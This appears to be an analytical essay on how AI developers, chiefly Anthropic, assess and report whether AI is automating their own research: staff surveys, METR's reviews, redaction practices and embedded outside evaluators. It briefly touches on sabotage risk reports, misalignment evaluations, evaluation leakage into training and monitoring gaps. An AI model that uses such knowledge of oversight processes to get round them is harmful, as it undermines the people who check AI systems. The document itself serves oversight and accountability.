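| Upper-bound estimate | 2.35 times as fast, with a 10% chance that the true figure is higher. If our uncertainty is wider than we think, this estimate rises to 2.85. Neither figure is a maximum. |
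| Realistic estimate | 1.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 0.96 to 2.35. The true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.5. |
| What the ranges cover | Errors in staff's estimates of the time they saved, chance in which projects we sampled, and doubt about how far extra output speeds up research. They do not cover techniques that we haven't tried. |
| Working conditions | Both estimates describe our research staff between July and September, using our standard scaffold and their normal computing budgets. |
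| Elicitation test | On 50 research tasks that we had not used for tuning, the model succeeded 40% of the time with our standard scaffold and one attempt. With our strongest scaffold and the best of ten attempts, it succeeded on 60%. We counted cheating as failure. Few staff work this way yet, so we left this gain out of both estimates. |
| Comparison with other developers | Our figures are not comparable with those of companies that used other conditions. We will run the tests again under any conditions you specify. |
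| Change since the last filing | Three months ago, our realistic estimate was 1.3 and the chance of having crossed was 11%. The same method would now give 1.43 and 17%. The rest of the rise comes from counting work that AI agents do overnight, which we previously left out. We have not changed the threshold. |
| What would change the conclusion | We will start extra safeguards and notify you within five working days if the chance reaches 25%. With our present uncertainty, that corresponds to a realistic estimate of 1.58. If growth continues at 10% a quarter, we will reach it in about seven weeks, before our next filing. Giving staff our next model could bring that date forward. |

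## Reporting to a company's own decision-makers

The executives who decide whether to release a model can see nearly all the evidence about it, without redactions, but more and more of that evidence is their colleagues' opinion. Once a model passes nearly every research task the company can write, the company has to ask its staff whether the model could do their jobs, and the executives may see only a one-line summary of the answers.

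Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. One team writes up the evidence on automated research and another criticises the write-up, before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The current threshold, replacing the whole research staff, is higher.

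### How 16 answers became "none"

The automated tests couldn't settle whether Opus 4.6 had the capability. Anthropic could have ruled it out if the model had scored below 0.6 on a suite of scaled-down research projects, but it scored 0.61. It also crossed the thresholds on most of the other research tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether three months of work on scaffolds and tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

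Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. This time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less are worse placed to judge it.

Five of the 16 gave an answer other than "unlikely". Several of them gave other answers that were inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

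| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 thought a replacement unlikely, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 put the chance below 50%; 1 never answered directly |
| Summary of results in the system card | 0 of 16 believed a replacement was possible within three months |
| Risk report | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
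| Risk rating in the same report | Very low |

An executive who read only Anthropic's risk report would not have learned that nearly a third of the staff had first given the opposite answer. The system card includes the first answers. It also describes the case for ruling out the capability as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and gives a high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

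### What METR found

In May 2026, METR published its review of the risk report's section on automated research, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR had seen the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

One of METR's main objections was that the survey's lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. METR rated this a significant issue. It gave the same rating to Anthropic's use of a survey as a main reason for ruling the capability out, because METR's own trials had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical of respondents' guesses about how capable a model they had hardly used could become with better scaffolds.

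The survey's framing favoured a "no" answer. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do, but considered it a minor issue.

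METR also classed the selective follow-up as a minor problem. Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, and people may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in conversation than to tick it on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though METR had read only summaries.

The missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" came from one of the five. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR still considered the error significant. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

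The risk report also assumed, without giving an argument, that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence.

METR concluded that the risk was very low after seeing later evidence from its own evaluations and from months of public use of Opus 4.6, with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original risk report alone. Anthropic's executives didn't have those months of experience when they approved the release, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the executives' evidence was good enough at the time.

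Checking odd answers is sensible, but checking only the answers on one side biases the count. Suppose 20 of 100 staff believe that a model meets the threshold, and 15% of people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. Then 17 people who believe the threshold is met and 12 who don't will tick "yes", for a first count of 29. If the company interviews only those 29, it correctly moves 12 of them to "no" and reports 17, but it never finds the 3 people who believed the threshold was met and ticked "no". The error is small here, but if a third of the 17 also give in and switch to "no" during the interview, the company will report about 11 when the true number is 20.

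### What fifteen answers can support

Taken at face value, the fifteen final answers of "less than 50%" are consistent with any average probability from 0% to just under 50%, because each respondent could have meant any number in that range.

The number of people who disagree is uncertain too. Suppose a share *q* of comparable staff think the model more likely than not to meet the threshold. The chance that 15 people picked at random include none of them is (1 − *q*)^15, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.18:

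(1 − 0.18)^15 ≈ 0.05

A result of 0 out of 15 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 18% of comparable staff thinking otherwise. At a company with 1,000 such people, that would be 180. In the first answers, the share was 5 out of 16, or 31%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 59%. Both calculations assume a random sample, which this was not. Anthropic also says that some of the experience staff drew on came from earlier versions of the model.

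The 18% is an upper limit on the share of colleagues who might hold a particular opinion. Neither it nor the 50% is the chance that the model has the capability. Colleagues can all be wrong together, because they use the same scaffold and hear the same stories about the model. A larger survey would lower the limit, to 5% if 59 people all answered "unlikely", but it would not reduce this shared error.

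How useful "less than 50%" is also depends on the probability at which the executives would act. If they think missing a real crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should act once the probability passes 10%. They can't tell from "less than 50%" whether to act, because it could mean 2% or 40%. A company should first work out the probability at which it would act, then choose answer options that show whether the estimate is above or below it.

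### Mythos Preview and Model 2

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One answered "yes" and four gave estimates of 50%. This time Anthropic published the answers without contacting anyone to clarify them. If the other 13 all thought a replacement was less likely than not, the average probability was between 17% and 53%.

The two surveys gave similar results, even though Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6 and staff estimates of their own output had roughly doubled. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance, compared with 5 of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. The samples are too small to rule out a real increase, and Anthropic may have asked different people. Staff may also have raised their standard for an entry-level researcher as models took over the easier parts of the work. Whatever the reason, executives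 couldn't have learned from these answers how much closer the company had come to the threshold.

Anthropic also relied on its employees' word to explain why its index of model capabilities bent upwards with Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the advances to learn whether AI had caused them, and they attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence on the point, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. The interviewees may well have been right, but they were judging how much of their own success was due to AI. The bend also reflects only the help that earlier models gave, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors, which the executives needed to know.

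Anthropic's confidence has fallen with each assessment. Its case was "more tenuous" in February, and in April it held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In August, SiliconANGLE reported, it wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. The threshold changed between February and April, so the three statements don't form a single series. None of them includes a probability, so confidence could have fallen from 99% to 95% or from 90% to 55%. An executive might reasonably do nothing about the smaller drop but a great deal about the larger one.

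By August, Anthropic had a newer internal test, CoBench, of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the scores from that month's risk report:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2, for internal use only | 62.8% |

Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview but scored 4.5 points lower. It may be worse at research, or scores may vary by several points from run to run. Executives need a range with each score to tell which.

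Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is large compared with its lead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, which was only 1.5 points. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress. He guesses that the company built Model 2 for a particular purpose and didn't give it all the general skills that raise a model's index score. If so, an executive who followed only the index would underestimate the model's ability to do the work that the threshold concerns.

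A score of 62.8% is also not a 62.8% chance of replacing a researcher, and it means little until someone decides what score would matter. Suppose a company decides in advance that 85% would show that a model could do most of its researchers' work. Model 2 would then be 22 points short, and two more gains as large as the last one would bring the score above 85%.

### Why insiders misjudge

People who work with a model every day know its faults. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because, in daily use, it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer formed this view by talking to employees and watching how research was going. To illustrate it, the company searched internal problem reports for typical failures. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model was writing, some of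 them after asking it to check its facts.

An employer would worry about that kind of mistake, but a search of problem reports doesn't show how many tutorials were fine. Familiarity can also lead people to overestimate a model, as when staff announced major contributions by Mythos Preview that turned out to be smaller when the company looked into them.

Pressure to release a model could affect the answers too. Anthropic's staff knew from the first line of the Opus 4.6 survey what their answers were for, and most employees want their company's products to ship. There is no evidence that this changed anyone's answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote "Yikes" about the company's reliance on a staff survey, though he thought every other developer's system was worse. In August he predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company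 would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically hadn't crossed the threshold.

With the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold that would require one. It did this so that complying with its policy wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. Acknowledging that a model has crossed the threshold also has fewer consequences for the company as a result, which makes it easier to be honest about it.

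Staff estimates can also simply be wrong. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. Some people do gain more than others, but probably not by that much. The best-known evidence on such estimates is still METR's trial of early 2025, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, and the developers' estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable. The result surprised the researchers as well as the developers, according to Fortune.

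That trial is now history. METR started a second one in August 2025, and AI seemed to help this time:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate and calls its own data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people from taking part.

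Executives therefore can't correct their staff's estimates by subtracting 40 points. That error was measured when people used weaker tools, and nobody has measured the error with current tools well. Correcting the estimates may also get harder, because surveys usually ask people to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, and fewer and fewer of them have recently worked without it.

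METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two questions that METR had designed to be equivalent produced noticeably different answers, so a company that changes its wording between surveys may mistake the effect of the new wording for progress.

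### A better survey question

METR recommends that companies let staff give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "less than 1%", use neutral wording, ask more people, and describe how long each person had used the model. For productivity, it advises asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers in preference to the people doing the work. A question that follows this advice might read:

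> Suppose a small team spent three months improving the scaffolds and tools for the new model. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model could then do all the work of an entry-level researcher in your area for a month, to a standard you would accept from a new colleague and with no more supervision than that colleague would need? What is your answer for the previous model? Roughly how many hours have you spent working with each model? What could you see in the next month that would most change your answer?

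The question about the previous model helps the company detect changes in staff's standards. If staff gave that model 20% in February and give it 5% in April, their idea of the job has changed, and the company can allow for this when it reads their answers about the new model.

The wording of the questions to staff mentions neither the threshold nor what the company expects. Staff should answer under code names to someone who has no part in the release, and that person should follow up with all of them or with a random selection. The report to executives should give the answers from both before and after the follow-up.

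Executives need to know how much AI speeds up research as well as whether it can replace researchers, because AI could speed research up greatly while humans still choose its direction. Managers should therefore also answer this question: "What fraction of the value of its research last month would your team have produced without AI?" An answer of one half means that AI doubled the value of the team's work, though progress will usually have less than doubled.

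It also helps to include a few forecasts that can be checked later, such as the chance that the model will finish a named project without help by 1 March. After several rounds, the company will know whose forecasts deserve more weight. METR hopes to make a similar check by surveying the same people again and comparing the gains they predicted with those they later report.

### A specimen memo

The invented developer from the earlier sections has to decide whether to give its next model to all its research staff. The memo uses the same estimates as the regulatory filing and adds a forecast that the next model will raise the realistic estimate from 1.5 to about 1.7, which would increase the chance of exceeding the threshold of 2 from 21% to 32%.

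> **Decision needed by 14 October: should all research staff get the next model?** We recommend giving it to 40 people for four weeks, and starting the extra safeguards before anyone else gets it. AI now makes our research about 1.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 0.96 to 2.35. There is a 21% chance that we have already crossed our threshold of 2, or 28% if we are underestimating our uncertainty. Under generous assumptions the speed-up is 2.35, or 2.85 with the wider uncertainty. If everyone gets the next model, we expect the chance of having crossed to rise to 32%, or 37% with the wider uncertainty. We have told the regulator that we will start extra safeguards at 25%. At the present rate of growth we will reach 25% in about seven weeks even without the new model. We asked 60 researchers how likely it is that we have already crossed, and the median answer was 15%. Twelve answered 50%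 or more, and ten still did after we had interviewed all 60. We have not used these answers to adjust the 21%, because staff share much of the same experience and could share the same mistakes. Two of our five reviewers disagree with the 21%. One puts the chance at 40%, because our strongest scaffold raised success on research tasks from 40% to 60% and she expects most staff to be using it within weeks. The other puts it at 10%, because he thinks staff overstate the time they save. During the pilot, we will count how many people switch scaffolds to test her view, and time similar tasks with and without AI to test his. The pilot will leave most staff without a better tool for four weeks, and if we are well below the threshold, that delay will have been unnecessary. We will review this decision on 11 November, or within two working days if the realistic estimate of the speed-up reaches 1.58,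 which corresponds to a 25% chance, or if our training methods improve more in one month than in any month last year. Only the chief executive can postpone the review, and must give the reasons in writing.

The trigger based on training methods exists because survey answers and test scores tend to arrive late. METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending as earlier signs of acceleration.

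The two reviewers should write the paragraph about their disagreement themselves. If the memo's main author summarises their views, "40%" can easily become "some reviewers were more cautious", and the chief executive won't know that one colleague thinks the chance is nearly twice the official figure.

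## Keeping the three versions consistent

The invented developer's chief executive can read in the memo that one of five reviewers puts the chance of having crossed the threshold at 40%, not 21%. Neither the public summary nor the regulatory filing mentions this reviewer. The figures in the three documents are consistent, but the executive still gets a more worrying picture than anyone outside the company.

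### Two summaries that misled

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated how often nuclear power plants would have serious accidents and how many people would die. The full study was long and technical, and far more people saw its executive summary. Charts in the summary compared 100 nuclear plants with air crashes, dam failures and other hazards, and made the plants look about as dangerous as meteorites. The nuclear curves included only deaths soon after an accident. The worst accident the team calculated would cause about 3,300 of these early deaths, as well as about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for some 30 years, or 45,000 in all.

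The Commission later appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and found that it had lent itself to misuse. The group thought Rasmussen's basic method was sound, but it couldn't tell whether his accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged that his error ranges were much too narrow. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary, more than three years after publishing it.

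The other case is from October 2002, when US intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and, within days, published an unclassified paper on them. Staff had begun the public paper months earlier as a separate document. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. In the classified estimate, the agencies first admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, then estimated its size. The public paper gave an estimate without the admission. Its drafters also turned opinions into statements of fact by cutting phrases such as "we judge".

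The public version also obscured disagreements between agencies. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing unmanned aircraft mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons, but the drafters left this dissent out. On other disputed points, they did not say which agencies disagreed. They also added a reference to possible biological attacks on the US homeland, which made the threat sound greater than in the classified version. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

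The Iraq drafters kept claims but removed their caveats. Rasmussen's charts showed figures for early deaths that matched the full study, but omitted a much larger group of deaths from the comparison. A procedure for shortening documents has to prevent both faults.

### One master table

A developer can write every version from a single table:

1. Give each estimate a row that also holds its range, test conditions, evidence date and any dissent. Calculate figures that depend on it, such as the chance of having crossed the threshold, instead of typing them in.
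2. Number the table and freeze it before anyone starts drafting, and print the number on every document.
3. Shorten by deleting whole rows. If a figure stays, its range, caveats and dissents stay with it. Put the plain wording of each figure in the table too ("about 1 in 5" for 21%), so that drafters don't have to invent one.
4. Keep any row that would change a reader's answer to the main question, which here is whether the company has crossed its threshold.
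5. Log every deletion and the reason for it.
6. Send each correction to everyone who received the error.

A rule that only whole rows may be deleted would have kept the words "little specific information" next to the size of Iraq's stockpile. The reactor charts would have included the cancer deaths under a second rule, that every row that matters to the main question must be kept.

The invented developer's three documents, written without this procedure, don't pass it:

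| Row in the master table | Public summary | Regulatory filing | Internal memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% chance of having crossed the threshold, or 28% if the uncertainty is wider | 21% only, as "about 1 in 5" | Both | Both |
| Realistic estimate of 1.5, with an 80% range of 0.96 to 2.35 | No range | Both | Both |
| Upper-bound estimate of 2.35, or 2.85 if the uncertainty is wider | 2.35 only | Both | Both |
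| Success with the strongest scaffold and ten attempts: 60%, up from 40% | Missing | Included | Included, without the ten attempts |
| Two reviewers' dissents: 40% and 10% | Missing | Missing | Both |
| Forecast once all staff have the next model: 32%, or 37% if the uncertainty is wider | Missing | Mentioned without a figure | Both |

Most of what the public summary omits is bad news. This can happen without anyone intending it, because writers who are short of space cut complications, and here most of the complications raise the estimate. Adding two sentences would correct much of this: "The chance could be 28% if we are underestimating our uncertainty. Two of our five reviewers disagree with our figure; one puts it at 40% and the other at 10%."

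The forecast is a harder case because it reveals when the company plans to give staff a new model. The company could reasonably keep that from the public for a few weeks. That reason doesn't apply to a regulator who receives the filing in confidence, so the filing should include the 32% figure.

Here is how the log might look after those repairs:

| Removed item | Removed from | Reason | Effect on a reader who saw it |
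|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the next model | Public summary, until the company announces the model | Reveals release plans | More worried |
| Design of the strongest scaffold | Public summary and filing | Would help competitors; its effect on the score stays in | None |
| Reviewers' names | Public summary and filing | Privacy; their estimates stay in | None |
| Staff survey, with a median answer of 15% | Public summary | Staff may answer less frankly if the results are public | Slightly less worried |

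The last column matters most because deletions can together slant the document even when there is a good reason for each one. A reviewer can spot the slant by counting how many deletions removed bad news.

Real logs are much less detailed. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed in a forum comment what had been removed from it: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of the removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list was only three lines long, so length doesn't justify omitting such a list, but a reason for each removal would have made it more useful.

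Corrections need the same care, because one mistake can affect several figures. Suppose the invented developer finds an arithmetic error, and its realistic estimate should have been 1.6, not 1.5. The 80% range becomes 1.02 to 2.51, and the chance of having crossed the threshold rises from 21% to 26%. The company had promised its regulator extra safeguards at 25%. If it corrects only the public summary, the regulator will still believe that the safeguards aren't due.

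Anthropic corrected one of its risk ratings in August 2026. In its February risk report, it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, where filters against biological weapons had been off for months. The Next Web reported that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it first published. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction, but a reader who had saved the February report would have had to open a different document six months later to find it. The company should also mark the correction on the original.

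### What METR could publish

METR's review of the February report shows how much control a company can have over an outside check. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could disclose whether it had. Anthropic made no redactions. Anthropic also held a general veto over publication. METR attributed the veto to the review process still being a pilot and wants to drop it from future agreements. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had used the veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared, but they wouldn't have known what was in it.

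"No redactions" could easily mislead readers, because it means only that Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review. The risk report still relied on evidence the public couldn't see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would correct the miscounted survey answer and restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in scaffolds. Only the original lists a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, so someone who saw only the updated version could think that Anthropic had presented everything properly the first time. Both versions include an appendix on the differences, and METR recommends the original.

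Companies had less control over the final text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve or block the report.

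Any company could withdraw for any reason before it approved the first non-public fact for publication, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. If five companies joined such an exercise and the one with the worst findings withdrew, the public would read an accurate report on the other four and couldn't tell that a fifth had taken part.

METR acknowledges other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. It sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices, and that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

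### What Anthropic removed in August

Anthropic said it removed two kinds of text from its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6: text that would directly help people misuse its models, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. The full report was available to an internal team that stress-tests the company's arguments, to technical staff more broadly, and to some outside reviewers. Anthropic asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, as it had done with a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025). METR read the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This is a good arrangement because many people can notice if a redaction hides something the public should know.

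METR received the private version of the August report, which covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic could again redact METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

The redactions mattered far more in METR's wider assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating, published on the same day in November. To make up for what it had to leave out, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That table is close to a public removal log, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

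Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms:

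- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that Claude judged among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

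Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the rating for misalignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile given more time, but it published the report anyway.

The criticisms concern misalignment more than research speed, but they show how to use such a review. Praise from a company's own model is weak evidence because the company trained it. A specific complaint is stronger evidence because someone with access to the files can check it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the complaints, but a company should make this comparison early enough to change the report.

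A single document can also state caveats that its conclusions don't reflect. Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic conceded a version of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their offices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will give evaluators deep access to the company and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports,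 but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The published terms of two of them can be set beside METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
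| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected evaluations and records | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work |

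Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete findings without redactions.

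The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for estimates of AI research capability, because a company may do its research with models it never releases. The public report would be accurate, but it would cover weaker models than the ones the board committee read about. Transluce's pilot covers alignment evaluations, so the problem doesn't arise in quite this form yet.

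Evaluators can partly make up for such limits by explaining them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of the pilot was OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo describe the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

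### What secrecy protects

The case for withholding evidence is unusually strong in this field because a detailed account of how AI speeds up one company's research would help others speed up theirs. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, gave the same reason and cited commercial sensitivity, but conceded that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work. Security is another good reason, since a description of gaps in monitoring would help an attacker. People may also write more frankly when they don't expect to be quoted, which is partly why legislators keep legal filings confidential.

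These reasons justify withholding methods much more than results. A competitor who learns that Anthropic's central estimate is just below 2 hasn't learned how to get there. The figure might encourage the competitor to spend more on automating its own research, but Anthropic had already announced that AI was speeding up its work significantly. Concern for frankness is a reason to keep drafts and interviews private, but it doesn't require hiding the final probability or the reviewers' disagreement.

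Honest redaction can still mislead, because alarming evidence in AI research is more likely to be secret. It tends to come from the newest models and the best methods, while reassuring evidence, such as a list of a released model's mistakes, is less sensitive. Suppose a company has twelve pieces of evidence, six suggesting that it has crossed its threshold and six suggesting that it hasn't. It removes four of the alarming pieces and one of the reassuring ones, each for a legitimate reason. The public sees two alarming pieces and five reassuring ones, and concludes that the company is probably below the threshold, although the full record is evenly balanced.

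The company could correct for this without revealing secrets by publishing the probability it calculated from all twelve pieces of evidence and adding that the missing pieces are more worrying than the rest. Readers would have to take its word for that, so an outside reviewer would help.

### What a reviewer can certify

A reviewer with the full record can confirm that the figures match in every version, that each removal fits the company's stated reasons, and that the evidence supports the public conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The claim "AI has less than a 25% chance of having doubled our research speed" is specific enough to check this way, but "the risk is low" is too vague unless the company has defined "low".

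Keeping different judgments separate also helps. In its February review, METR graded whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supported each claim, and separately recorded whether METR agreed. A company that quoted METR's agreement but left out its objections to the reasoning would mislead readers, even if the quotation were accurate.

A reviewer can't certify that the full record is complete, because relevant evidence may exist that nobody thought to ask for. During METR's assessment between August and October, Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Even if the three versions agree, the estimate can be wrong. An accurate summary of the Reactor Safety Study would have repeated its overconfident error ranges, and the Senate committee found that the classified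 estimate on Iraq had itself overstated the intelligence.

A useful certificate for the invented developer would therefore include the gaps:

> We compared the public summary, the regulatory filing and the internal memo with version 7 of the company's master table, and every figure matches. We read all 14 passages that the company removed from the public summary. Twelve fit its stated reasons, and it has restored one of the two that did not. The remaining removals make the public summary slightly more reassuring than the full table. We received 26 of the 30 items of evidence we requested, and the missing four concern the next model. We did not test any models. Our conclusion depends partly on evidence that the public cannot see. We put the chance that the company has crossed its threshold at between 15% and 35%.

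The company should add that last range to version 8 of the table, in the same row as its own 21%, so that all three documents include the range next time.
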